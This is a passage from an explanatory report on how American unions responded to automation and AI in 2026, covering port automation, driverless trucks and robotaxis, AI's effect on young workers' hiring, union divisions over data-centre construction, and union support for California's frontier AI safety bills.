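The contract defines "fully automated" narrowly, as "devoid of human interaction". If Daggett's figure is right, a semi-automated crane does 95% of its work alone and needs a person for the other 5%. In theory, one operator could look after twenty cranes, and none would count as fully automated. The staffing rule therefore protects more jobs than the ban does. According to FreightWaves, Daggett expected the two sides to count the positions a machine affects before it arrives and decide how many people the new equipment needs. Workers whose positions disappear would move to other jobs in the same craft, with similar hours and pay at contract rates, and the employer would train people for any new work. Each port would settle the details locally.

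An employer who has to keep paying displaced workers saves little on wages, at least until they retire. A crane that replaces them is therefore worth buying only if it makes better use of scarce land or moves containers faster. The restriction most discourages machines that save only labour.

### How California kept driverless trucks out

The Teamsters, the main union of American truck drivers, relied on a state ban instead of a contract. California prohibited self-driving vehicles over 10,000 pounds for about a decade. By 2026 it was the only state with such a ban, and it had kept the ban partly because of union objections about jobs (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*).

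A regulator can lift its own ban, so the union tried to put a requirement for human drivers into law. In 2023 the legislature passed AB 316, which would have required a safety driver in heavy self-driving trucks for at least five years. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, writing that the existing rules were sufficient and the bill was "not needed at this time" (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV*, 2023). The DMV, or Department of Motor Vehicles, regulates self-driving vehicles and answers to the governor. Newsom vetoed a second Teamsters bill in 2024. The union then supported another, AB 33, which passed an Assembly committee, according to LAist.

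Meanwhile the DMV was preparing to lift the ban. It published a draft in August 2024, revised it three times and adopted the final rules on 28 April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test its trucks for 500,000 miles with a safety driver, then another 500,000 without one, before it can apply to use them commercially. It must also submit a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle and its operation are safe.

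The final rules are looser than the first draft in at least one respect. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the draft would have restricted heavy trucks to roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more. The final rules prohibit testing only on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, except when a truck is taking a direct route to its destination.

### The Teamsters' lawsuit

Teamsters California sued the DMV and other state agencies on 5 August 2026 over rules for self-driving trucks. California law requires a detailed economic study of any regulation with an impact above $50 million in its first year. The DMV estimated an impact of $5.8 million and did no such study. The union estimated almost $288 million in direct costs, or $576 million with indirect ones, according to Riquelmy's *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*. The union also says the rules could eventually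 eliminate the jobs of more than 200,000 employed truck drivers, while the DMV expected them to eliminate none. A similar number of self-employed drivers could lose their work, according to Engadget's *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*.

The two estimates cover different periods. The union's $288 million estimate depends on what companies will spend in California in the first year on buildings, trucks, technicians and test drivers. Most of this spending would create jobs at first. The loss of 200,000 jobs would come later, if at all, so it does little to show that the first-year impact exceeds $50 million. The Reason Foundation's *Organized labor takes aim at California’s driverless truck rules* defends the DMV's lower figure on the ground that companies will need a long time to qualify for commercial permits. That reasoning is plausible for job losses,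 but companies have to buy trucks and hire staff before they can qualify.

Another critic, the R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026), grants that the procedural complaint may have merit but objects that the union wants the rules repealed and has not asked for the missing study. But according to Riquelmy, the union also wants the judge to declare the rules a major regulation, which would make the study compulsory. R Street adds that the early Teamsters, who drove horses, accepted the motor car and organized its drivers. However, motor trucks still needed drivers, so the union could recruit whoever replaced its members, which it cannot do when the replacement is software.

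Days after the suit, the DMV gave its first heavy-truck testing permits to Aurora and Kodiak. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that Kodiak was already running a handful of trucks with safety drivers around its Mountain View office. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

The union may not need to win in court, because Xavier Becerra, who won the election for governor in November, had promised to reverse the truck rules (Teamsters, 2026). The promise stands out because he made few others (LAist, *Xavier Becerra is California's next governor*, 2026). In March he wrote on social media that "Trucks still need drivers", though Engadget reports that he did so only after unions pressured him. He takes office on 4 January 2027 (Swaim, *Becerra Welcomes California's Special-Interest Machine*, 2026).

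If the union wins only the lawsuit, the DMV could do the study and adopt the same rules again. The last attempt took 20 months from first draft to approval. If Becerra keeps his promise, the ban could last as long as he is in office, and a later governor could lift it again. The Teamsters have reason to keep seeking a law, and the next governor may be willing to sign one.

### Robotaxis in Massachusetts

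Massachusetts has not legalized driverless taxis, so the unions there only have to block a change in the law. In 2025 legislators considered two opposing bills. Teamsters (2025) supported the one that would require a human operator in every self-driving vehicle and opposed the one that Waymo had sponsored. That October, Boston councillors proposed an ordinance that would also require an operator on board and keep the cars out of the city until it had studied their effect on drivers' jobs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025).

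Waymo seems to have come closest to legal driverless service in Massachusetts in 2026, when Governor Maura Healey's administration planned to legalize driverless ride services through the Mass Wins Act, an economic development bill. The administration dropped the provision that spring after the state's economic development secretary, Eric Paley, met labour leaders, including representatives of the App Drivers Union. The union represents more than 70,000 Uber and Lyft drivers and was the first of its kind in the country. The Boston Globe revealed this on 30 November, and Wilkins (2026) summarizes its report in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*.

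Wilkins credits the union with forcing the governor to retreat. Paley's statement to the Globe is vaguer and mentions hearing from employers and communities as well as labour. The timing fits Wilkins's explanation, and Mark Fagan, a transport consultant who teaches at Harvard, told the Globe that unions are "a pretty substantial voting bloc". The drivers did this without a strike. They are an exception to the usual pattern, in which threatened groups had organized long before the machine arrived, because most of them had been too scattered to organize until state law let them form a union.

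Public opinion probably helped. In a poll reported by MASSterList, three quarters of Massachusetts voters and two thirds of Boston voters opposed driverless vehicles. A coalition that includes the App Drivers Union paid for the poll, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Politicians in other states have also retreated. In February 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York withdrew a proposal to allow self-driving services outside New York City.

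### Minneapolis and Washington

In September 2026, four Minneapolis city councillors, nearly a third of the council, proposed requiring a licensed driver in every self-driving car. This "safety monitor" would have immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator, and would earn at least the minimum wage. Rogelberg (2026), in *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*, reports that the council planned a hearing on 22 September and that the ordinance, if passed, would take effect in October 2027. The mayor had not endorsed it. Boston's 2025 proposal was much the same, although Rogelberg writes that no other city had proposed anything similar.

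Waymo called the Minneapolis ordinance a "de facto ban", and it nearly is one for a company that wants to save on drivers. Suppose a monitor costs $18 an hour and the car carries two passengers an hour. The monitor then adds $9 per passenger, on top of the cost of the sensors and software. In the earlier model, the rule makes S zero or less. Waymo was already testing fewer than ten cars in the area with people in the driver's seat, and the ordinance would let those tests continue.

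In November 2026 Charles Allen, who chairs the transport committee of the Washington, DC, council, revised his bill to allow each company 200 driverless vehicles and the whole city 800. An earlier version let the transport department raise the cap, but any increase would now need new legislation. The bill would also give rideshare drivers, and independent contractors who repair the vehicles, the right to organize and bargain collectively. Federal law generally does not give contractors that right. Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, calls the combination unprecedented.

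Allen's bill also contains a small buyout. Companies would pay 7.5 cents a mile and $750 a vehicle. For the first three years, a quarter of the money left after administrative costs would go to retraining displaced drivers. If 800 cars each drove 40,000 miles a year, the mileage fee would raise $2.4 million, of which at most $600,000 would go to retraining, or $600 each for 1,000 displaced drivers. The right to organize could be worth more to them, although the companies they would bargain with could replace them with robotaxis once the cap rose.

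The council had not passed the bill by 10 November. Even if the council passes it before the end of the year, Rogers expects no paid service before 2028, because the bill needs funding and a congressional review, and the applications and tests will take months.

### Crashes, closures and livelihoods

The best argument against these limits is that they may lead to more deaths. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which Fortune reported in November, found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance in similar conditions. Waymo has an obvious interest in this result, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found, in a study published in July, that Waymo's cars crash less often than human-driven ones. A city that keeps them out may therefore protect drivers' incomes while allowing more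 people to be injured in crashes.

Supporters of limits point to failures that do not appear in injury figures. Waymo cars blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025. In November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. Waymo said nobody was hurt, but a stopped car can delay an ambulance. The car site Carscoops also reported two Waymo recalls that month. These are good reasons for rules on emergencies and road closures, such as the DMV's requirement that companies clear an emergency zone within two minutes of an order. The case for putting a driver in every car is weaker unless the driver can reliably prevent such failures.

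Neither side can safely assume that the robotaxi record applies to trucks, so judging whether automation makes trucking safer will require crash data from driverless trucks. The Teamsters say the dangers grow "exponentially" with vehicles up to 16 times heavier, but give no crash figures for driverless trucks. The Reason Foundation suggests that automation could eliminate the nine in ten crashes caused by human error, though software can also make errors. The researcher Noah Goodall told LAist that truck crashes are severe enough that even a small improvement would matter.

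The argument about livelihoods does not depend on the crash figures. Boston councillor Enrique Pepén named "the loss of jobs and livelihoods" as his main concern in Understanding AI's *Unions want to ban driverless taxis*. How quickly those jobs would go is less certain. A union leader quoted in the Worcester Business Journal's *Union pushes back against bill blocking municipalities from banning autonomous cars* expected driverless vehicles to displace all 70,000 app drivers in Massachusetts. Rogelberg cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that robotaxis will have about 8% of the American rideshare market by 2030. If Massachusetts followed that forecast and work fell in proportion, the state would lose the work of about 5,600 drivers. The forecast could easily be too low, and a city that robotaxi companies favour would lose more than the average.

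In these disputes, the losses from automation are concentrated among drivers, while the benefits are spread across passengers, including those who would have avoided a crash in a driverless vehicle but will never know it.

### Why local vetoes do not stop the technology

A veto's advantage over a union contract is that it applies to every company in the area, including those with no union. But it has no force outside the city or state that imposes it. While California banned driverless trucks, developers tested them in Texas and other states. Aurora, which later got one of California's first permits, completed a 1,000-mile driverless trip outside the state. Waymo's fleet grew from 700 cars in early 2025 to about 4,000 by September 2026, even though Boston and most of New York State remained closed to it.

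California's new rules also let companies count much of that outside experience. Only 200,000 of the million test miles a trucking company needs have to be driven in the state, according to the Reason Foundation. Five trucks that each drove 100,000 miles a year could cover that distance in less than five months. The years of testing in Texas therefore reduce the extra time that California's drivers will have once the state lifts its ban.

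A ban by a big state can still reduce a company's revenue, and California has more employed truck drivers than any other state, but companies can avoid much of the ban's effect. A load from Los Angeles to Dallas travels about 1,400 miles, only about 230 of them in California. A human could drive the trailer to the Arizona border, and a driverless truck could take it the rest of the way. The ban would protect the job of the driver who covers the California miles, but not the long-haul driver's.

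Local vetoes have even less effect on development. Waymo cannot offer driverless rides in Boston, but it has been testing its newest system there with the city's snow and narrow streets in mind. What it learns can improve its cars in every city that lets them operate.

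## Which workers AI threatens, which it employs, and how unions divided in 2026

Dockworkers and drivers know which machines would replace them, and most of those who fought automation in 2026 had a union. Young applicants for office jobs seem to be the first people to lose work to chatbots and coding tools, and they rarely have a union. Electricians, pipefitters and other construction workers are better organized, and many have more work than they have had in decades because AI companies are hiring them to build data centres, the warehouses full of computers used to train and run AI systems. In 2026 American unions looked for a common position on AI but took opposing sides in a fight in Congress.

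### Fewer openings for beginners

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from American payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. They followed the same firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers, every month from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into five groups by how many of the tasks a language model could plausibly take over.

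From the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 until June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, there would have been 110 of them for every 100 in 2022, but there were only 89. The shortfall is therefore

1 − 89/110 = 19%

By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Total employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample, so AI has not caused mass unemployment.

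Most of the shortfall comes from firms hiring fewer young people, and much less from dismissals and resignations. The shortfall is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use it as an assistant.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they adjust for education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. ADP's records also show a bigger gap than national surveys do. In a shorter summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they trace most of that discrepancy to education, health care and public administration. But the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer jobs, and it kept growing long after interest rates had peaked, so a slump in the technology industry or high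 interest rates can hardly be the whole explanation. Nor can a general slump in youth hiring, because young people's employment grew in the less exposed jobs. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, other researchers have found similar falls in hiring in the United States and Britain.

French firms expect generative AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years, according to a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026, reported by Genre and Parpais. Two thirds of the firms with 20 or more employees already used the technology. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) calls the net effect uncertain in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), because higher productivity could also increase the demand for labour.

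### Why people who are never hired are hard to organize

Suppose a firm has 100 junior employees, and a quarter of them leave or are promoted each year. If it stops replacing them because AI can do some of their work, it will have 75 after one year, 56 after two and 42 after three. It has not dismissed anybody, so the remaining staff may have no complaint. The 75 people it would otherwise have hired in that time do not know that they would have been hired, because they applied to many firms and cannot tell whether AI played a part in any particular rejection.

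These applicants may each have lost a lot, as Olson's argument about small groups with high stakes requires, but they have no workplace to picket or dues to withhold. The people who would have succeeded telephone operators were in the same position in the 1920s, when many were still at school.

A strong union inside the firm might not help applicants either, because only its members elect its leaders. New York's printers and the Pacific longshoremen protected people who already had jobs and let employers save money by hiring fewer people later. A union of office workers could reasonably make the same deal over AI. Hollywood's writers are an exception, since their contract sets a minimum number of writers for most series, whoever they are. Writers look for a new job every time a show ends, so most applicants are already union members.

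Few exposed workers have a union. About 11% of American construction workers belonged to one in 2025, compared with 5.9% of other private-sector workers, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures cited in Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). Software developers and customer service agents, two of the exposed occupations that Brynjolfsson and colleagues examine, mostly work for private companies outside construction. The 5.9% is an average across very different industries, so it is only a rough guide to union membership in any one occupation. Still, the workers with the clearest losses so far are young, and many of them do not yet have an employer a union could bargain with.

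Some workers who are exposed or partly exposed to AI, including actors, nurses and teachers, have strong unions. Their objections are therefore more likely to be heard than those of a 23-year-old who cannot find a first job in programming.

### Money, votes or limits

Workers who lose out to a machine might ask for compensation, vote against the government or demand limits on the technology. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) studied the first two responses in a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Jacobs works at Oxford and at Google DeepMind, which supported the research.

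Workers in the survey said what guaranteed income, as a share of their salary, would persuade them to leave their job. Most would leave for their full salary, but 20% would stay even if offered 120% of it. The median was 80% of salary for people who valued the work for its own sake, 70% for those who worked mainly for the pay and 60% for those who cared most about status. Many in the last group planned to start a business or find another job.

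In the earlier model, this makes L less than a full salary for most workers, which leaves plenty of room for a buyout. About a fifth of those surveyed said they would not leave at any price. People who thought AI was likely to automate their job wanted less money to leave it, perhaps because they thought the job would not last. But the survey asked a hypothetical question about leaving voluntarily, which is very different from losing a job, and an employer's offer would probably fall well short of a guaranteed income for life.

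Research on voting casts doubt on compensation as a reliable way to prevent a political backlash. The studies that Jacobs reviews link automation to support for right-wing populist parties, even where displaced workers already receive benefits. These parties often don't promise more welfare spending, which people who lose income might be expected to vote for. One explanation is that benefits replace the pay but not the status or sense of purpose that came with the job. In Jacobs's own survey, people who worked mainly for the money were the most in favour of redistribution. Among the others, expecting AI to harm their industry went with a steeper rise in the belief that the political system is "rigged".

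A backlash of this kind may not slow AI. Angry voters can replace a government without agreeing on what the next one should do about technology. President Trump supported the East Coast dockworkers against automated cranes in 2024, but in 2026 he signed a law to speed up the projects that power data centres.

Voters clearly like limits when a pollster describes them. In May 2026 the AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 unions with nearly 15 million members, released a poll it had commissioned from David Binder Research. People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI* reports that it covered 1,164 registered voters, including an extra sample of 364 union members, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Among the findings were these:

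| Statement | Support |
|---|---|
| A person should make the final decision on issues that affect individual workers | 95% |
| Employers should say in advance if they use AI to monitor work | 94% |
| Workers should have a say in how technology for their jobs is designed | 85% |
| Unions should have stronger contracts | 75% |

Every protection the poll tested had at least 75% support, which suggests that the questions were easy to agree with. In the reported questions, voters did not have to accept higher prices or fewer construction jobs in return. The poll is better evidence that the federation had chosen popular demands than that voters would make sacrifices for them. Only 38% rated unions positively on AI, though this was more than the Democrats (17%), Republicans (10%) and employers (6%) combined.

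The unions' own demands were mostly of the same kind. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* reports that leaders at the federation's convention in June objected to software that monitors workers, discriminatory algorithms and digital replicas. Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers wanted a 32-hour working week. Nurses objected to software that helps hospitals set staffing levels and automates the handover of patients between shifts. *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu, 2026) reports that their union has made some hospitals negotiate over these systems but has not been able to stop their use altogether. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, said its members were "anti-greed" and did not oppose technology.

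### The moratorium bill

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building AI data centres that would last until Congress passed protections against AI's harms, including workplace rules. Companies use data centres to train AI systems as well as run them, so a moratorium could affect frontier development directly, which none of the strikes and contracts described so far could do.

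Union leaders joined Sanders at a press conference in April. Shuler called the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous", according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*. To anyone watching, the labour movement must have seemed to be behind the bill. But Bloomberg Law found that only two of the leaders there, from the nurses' and flight attendants' unions, had explicitly supported a slowdown, and only the nurses' union had formally endorsed the bill. By mid-June the main positions were as follows:

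| Organization | At the April event? | Position on the moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| National Nurses United | Yes | Formally endorsed it |
| Association of Flight Attendants | Yes | President wanted a slowdown; no formal endorsement |
| American Federation of Teachers | Yes | Did not support it; wanted safeguards |
| AFL-CIO | Yes | Wanted union jobs and rules on AI |
| International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers | No | Campaigned against it |

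The teachers' federation was divided, because one of its affiliates, the American Association of University Professors, had endorsed the moratorium. Randi Weingarten, its president, said the federation was "deferring to the AFL-CIO within our big labor family". The federation also had a partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI.

The electrical workers' union (IBEW), which has about 900,000 members, was the bill's most active opponent in the labour movement. In May it sent members a memo urging them to lobby Congress against any ban on building data centres and to support strong labour standards for the projects instead. The union argued that a ban would "eliminate critical opportunities for union workers". Members of Congress who might have supported the bill as a favour to labour now had a large union asking them to vote against it.

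### Who builds the data centres

Some building trades unions depended heavily on data centres for work. *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026) reports a union estimate that data centres provided at least half of the hours worked by members of IBEW Local 26, an electricians' union in the Washington area. In central Ohio, they provided at least 40% of the hours worked by members of the building trades. Boilermakers Local 154, in Pennsylvania, had recruited no apprentices for four years while power plants closed, but was now assembling a class of more than 200.

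Data centres made up only 2.3% of American construction spending, according to Bloomberg Law, but they mattered more than their share suggests because other work was shrinking. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that private nonresidential construction spending outside data centres was nearly 8% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier. In July, data centres accounted for all the growth in nonresidential construction.

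The technology companies have turned this shared interest into formal agreements. In March OpenAI and North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), whose 14 unions represent more than 3 million workers, announced a partnership on apprenticeships and labour standards. In April NABTU announced a labour agreement for the Stargate campus that Oracle and OpenAI are building in Michigan. Microsoft expanded a training partnership with NABTU the same month, and Google gave $10 million to a union-backed programme for electricians.

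These agreements give the companies trained workers and political help. Union members speak in favour of data centres at council meetings, where they are sometimes the only supporters. Residents who dislike a technology company may still listen to neighbours who need the work. Mike Monroe, NABTU's chief of staff, told Bloomberg Law that companies value how its unions engage with the community.

Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, thinks refusing data centre work would achieve nothing. If his union declared a moratorium, "the data centers would still be getting built", he told Levy. According to the union's own survey, his members work on more than 90% of data centre projects. But an industry association estimates that only about a third of the labour is likely to be unionized, so non-union contractors could continue building.

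McManus is probably right that a boycott would not stop construction, but it could slow it. If union members do a third of the work and companies can replace only half of them, the workforce would shrink by a sixth and a 24-month project would take about 29 months. Companies racing to build AI would pay a good deal to avoid a five-month delay, and those that say they need hundreds of thousands more skilled workers would struggle to replace many electricians at once. The building trades may therefore be near a chokepoint in AI's growth. But their members would lose work in a boycott, and many of the jobs it might save belong to other people.

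### Unions in the state legislatures

State lawmakers introduced more than 300 bills to restrain data centres in 2026, including bans in 11 states. Plautz (2026), in *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*, describes how unions influenced several of them:

| State | Proposal | What unions did | Result by June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | Study of restrictions, later with a temporary ban | Withdrew their support when lawmakers added the ban | Governor vetoed it |
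| Colorado | Clean-energy requirements and other limits | Opposed it even after the sponsor added tax breaks | Sponsor withdrew it |
| Illinois | Two-year pause in tax incentives | Operating engineers opposed it | Left out of the budget |
| New Jersey | Wage and labour standards for projects that get tax breaks | Carpenters lobbied for it | Moved quickly through the legislature |

Technology companies also lobbied against many of the failed bills, but they usually have less influence over Democratic legislators than unions do. Cathy Kipp, the sponsor in Colorado, said her bill "was never going to get through without labor support". In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro wrote proposed standards for data centres with union leaders, who got a requirement that each project create at least 200 construction jobs. The standards would restrict data centres in some ways but give the unions more reason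 to want data centres built.

Union support for data centres could not always overcome public opposition. The share of Americans against having one nearby rose from 49% in March to 61% in July, according to an Annenberg poll cited in Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement*. That July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the country's first statewide moratorium. Texas, which had long courted the industry, then paused new grid connections for data centres until the state completed an audit.

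### The June resolution

When the AFL-CIO met in Minneapolis in June, some affiliates wanted to halt data centre construction, while others had members working on it. Delegates easily passed a resolution that called for union labour on data centres and for technology companies to pay their share of energy and water costs. It also sought protection for intellectual property and disclosure when employers use AI in hiring. Chrissy Lynch, who leads the federation in Massachusetts, was among those who rejected a moratorium, telling Axios that "we can build data centers responsibly".

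Sara Nelson of the flight attendants' union said the resolution fell short. She wanted all the unions "in one room" to discuss how AI affected each of them and how to build it around people from the start.

A simple example shows why a federation might settle on labour standards even if a moratorium would help its members more in total. The figures below are invented, and compare each policy with doing nothing:

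| Policy | Gain to building trades | Gain to other members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | −$5 billion | +$8 billion | +$3 billion |
| Labour standards and workplace rules | +$2 billion | +$0.5 billion | +$2.5 billion |

The moratorium has the higher total, but the building trades would lose from it and have good reason to oppose it. Both groups gain from the standards. In principle, the other members could pay the building trades $6 billion to accept a moratorium, leaving both better off. This would reverse the usual buyout, since threatened workers would be paying others to give up work on the technology that threatens them. In practice, they have no way to raise the money, especially since their own losses are uncertain and may be years away, while an electrician would lose wages next month.

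Parker described the same problem within individual unions that represent many occupations, and the AFL-CIO had already faced it over climate policy. Construction unions supported the Keystone XL oil pipeline, which Presidents Obama and Biden opposed. In 2019 the AFL-CIO criticized the Green New Deal for promises that were "not achievable or realistic", according to Heatmap's *The Crucial Hardhat Union That Has Yet to Endorse the Permitting Bill* (2026). Todd Vachon, a labour researcher at Rutgers, told Bloomberg Law that the federation eventually found a way to manage these divisions, but he thinks AI will be harder because the technology itself threatens jobs.

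In August Don Slaiman, the political coordinator of IBEW Local 26, argued in *The New York Times* that people who enjoy streaming films and using chatbots should support data centres. Tyler Turner, president of a union of office workers, replied in *The Guardian* that labour should unite against building data centres because of the technology they make possible. Slaiman also disputes the common objection that data-centre jobs are temporary, because his members expect to upgrade the equipment for years.

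### The November vote and the December law

Data centres were an issue in races and ballot measures across the country in the November midterms, and Mills Rodrigo describes the campaigns against them as a success. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, went further in *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), declaring that voters had rejected the build-out and elected supporters of moratoria. The ballot measures show that many people oppose local projects, but votes for candidates are much harder to interpret because those races were also about other issues.

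Within a month Congress moved in the other direction by passing the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which two Democratic and two Republican senators had introduced in September. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November, and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December. President Trump signed it on 3 December, according to The White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (2026) calls it the biggest overhaul of the federal permitting process in decades.

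The Act sets faster timelines for permits, narrows environmental reviews and limits lawsuits. It applies to pipelines, power lines and solar farms, and focuses little on data centres. But Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy*, considers it very much a data centre bill because electricity is the main obstacle to new AI infrastructure. Making power projects easier to build could give AI companies more computing capacity sooner.

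The Act also directs federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) estimates that this could raise about $55 billion for transmission over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under the old policy. The AFL-CIO made a similar demand in June, but the Act does not include the workplace rules on AI that the federation had also requested.

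Unions split over the Act much as they had over the moratorium, though for more varied reasons. Most construction unions supported it. The IBEW had not yet endorsed it in early October, and Heatmap links that hesitation to the union's closeness to electric utilities. On the day of the House vote, the Boilermakers Union's *Permitting Reform Vote Is TODAY* (2026) told members they were losing work because of delayed permits and listed NABTU and the AFL-CIO as supporters. The next day, the union celebrated the Act's passage.

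*Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the nurses' union, the National Education Association and several public-employee unions opposed BAAJA. The flight attendants also opposed it and wanted a new bill in the next Congress with minimum standards for jobs and the environment. Johnson groups the Pacific dockworkers with them as opponents of a law that favours data centres. But the dockworkers' letter (ILWU, 2026) is about environmental reviews, court challenges and construction on public land. It does not mention AI replacing workers, so their opposition is weak evidence of whether they would join a campaign to slow AI.

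Supporters had a reason to hurry because Democrats were about to take control of the House, and most House Democrats voted against the Act. A future Congress could pass a moratorium, but while Trump is in office it would need his signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Whether the two groups could bargain together

The division may not be permanent. Jacobin argues that public anger at data centres puts construction unions in a good position to demand safety, job protection and a share of AI companies' profits. These unions could use the companies' need for builders and political allies to win terms for workers threatened by AI, without giving up the construction jobs.

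Unions may find political support easier to use as leverage than a strike. An electrician on a data centre usually works for a contractor, so a strike aimed at the AI company would probably be illegal. But a union can decide whether to speak for a project at a council meeting. Suppose its support raises the chance of approval from 50% to 80%, and approval is worth $500 million to the developer. The support is then worth up to $150 million. The union could ask for better wages and apprenticeships, or it could use some of that bargaining power to seek a promise about how the AI company's systems may be used.

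The levy that a few recording musicians won in the 1940s for the many who never recorded is a partial precedent. But both groups belonged to the same union, and the recording musicians still eventually rebelled. Electricians and office workers have separate unions with separately elected leaders, so persuading electricians to give up part of a raise for somebody else's job would be even harder.

A promise would also have to bind the companies that employ the workers at risk. OpenAI could agree not to replace its own office staff with AI, but it cannot easily stop its customers from replacing theirs. A promise to pay for retraining, or into a fund for displaced workers, would be easier to enforce and would leave the technology unrestricted. A company might accept such terms because they let construction continue.

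Kate Andrias, a law professor at Columbia, told Plautz that other workers' organizations and local residents should join the building trades in negotiations from the start. The agreements so far mostly cover construction jobs, training and labour standards. In October building trades unions formed a broader coalition to seek "common-sense" rules for data centres, but their partners were businesses, according to Law360's *Coalition Shows Tension In Union Response To Data Centers*.

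## Unions and the restraint of catastrophic AI risk

American unions have mostly fought AI systems that threaten their own members' jobs. Several have also backed laws meant to prevent AI catastrophes, and on 1 December 2026 the president of the teachers' federation called for a pause on the most dangerous systems. People who want to restrain frontier AI development could benefit from union support, but their interests and the unions' only partly overlap.

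### California's frontier AI bills

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models, including some that did not exist yet. The June version covered new models trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have required developers to assess these models, barred them from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and required outside audits from 2028. *SB 1047*, a June 2024 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists only one union among the bill's registered supporters, the state branch of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU).

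More unions supported the bill by the time Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047* (2024), the bill's sponsors (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) also named SAG-AFTRA, the Iron Workers, the United Food and Commercial Workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions as supporters.

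SAG-AFTRA stayed out of the debate over SB 1047 until 9 September, after the legislature had voted. Its lobbyist, Shane Gusman, then wrote to Newsom about fake nude images of its members and called the bill "a measured first step", though it had very little to do with such images. On 17 September, twelve days before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed two bills on digital replicas at the union's headquarters. The union had campaigned for both, and they placed little burden on AI developers.

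California adopted a milder law, SB 53, in 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents and protect certain employees who raise concerns, but it does not stop them from releasing anything. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists three labour organizations in support: the state federation, SEIU California and a district council of the Iron Workers. By then, lawmakers had removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The law also provides for a public computing cluster and gives labour organizations three of the 14 seats on the body that will plan it.

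Unions joined these campaigns but did not lead them. AI safety groups and an economic policy group sponsored both bills. The state federation sponsored its own AI bill, the California Legislature's *SB 947* (2026), to limit how employers use software to discipline and dismiss workers. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws too, but the record of union support is clearest in California.

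### The fight over federal override

Congress can override state laws, and AI companies have repeatedly asked it to. In June 2025 a Senate committee proposed to stop states from enforcing AI regulations for ten years. The AFL-CIO (2025) and 32 other labour bodies asked senators to remove the provision. The electricians', boilermakers' and iron workers' unions all signed the request, although their members build data centres. A state law on hiring software, for example, takes no work away from electricians, so the unions could agree to oppose the provision much more easily than they could agree to support a moratorium on data centre construction.

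Their letter is about harms such as secret algorithms that assign patients to nurses, surveillance of warehouse workers and the use of performers' likenesses. It does not mention AI escaping human control or helping somebody build a weapon, though the unions warned that nobody could predict what new harms might appear within a year. The NewsGuild-CWA (2025), a union of journalists, told senators that it did not oppose the use of AI and had already won more than three dozen contracts that cover it.

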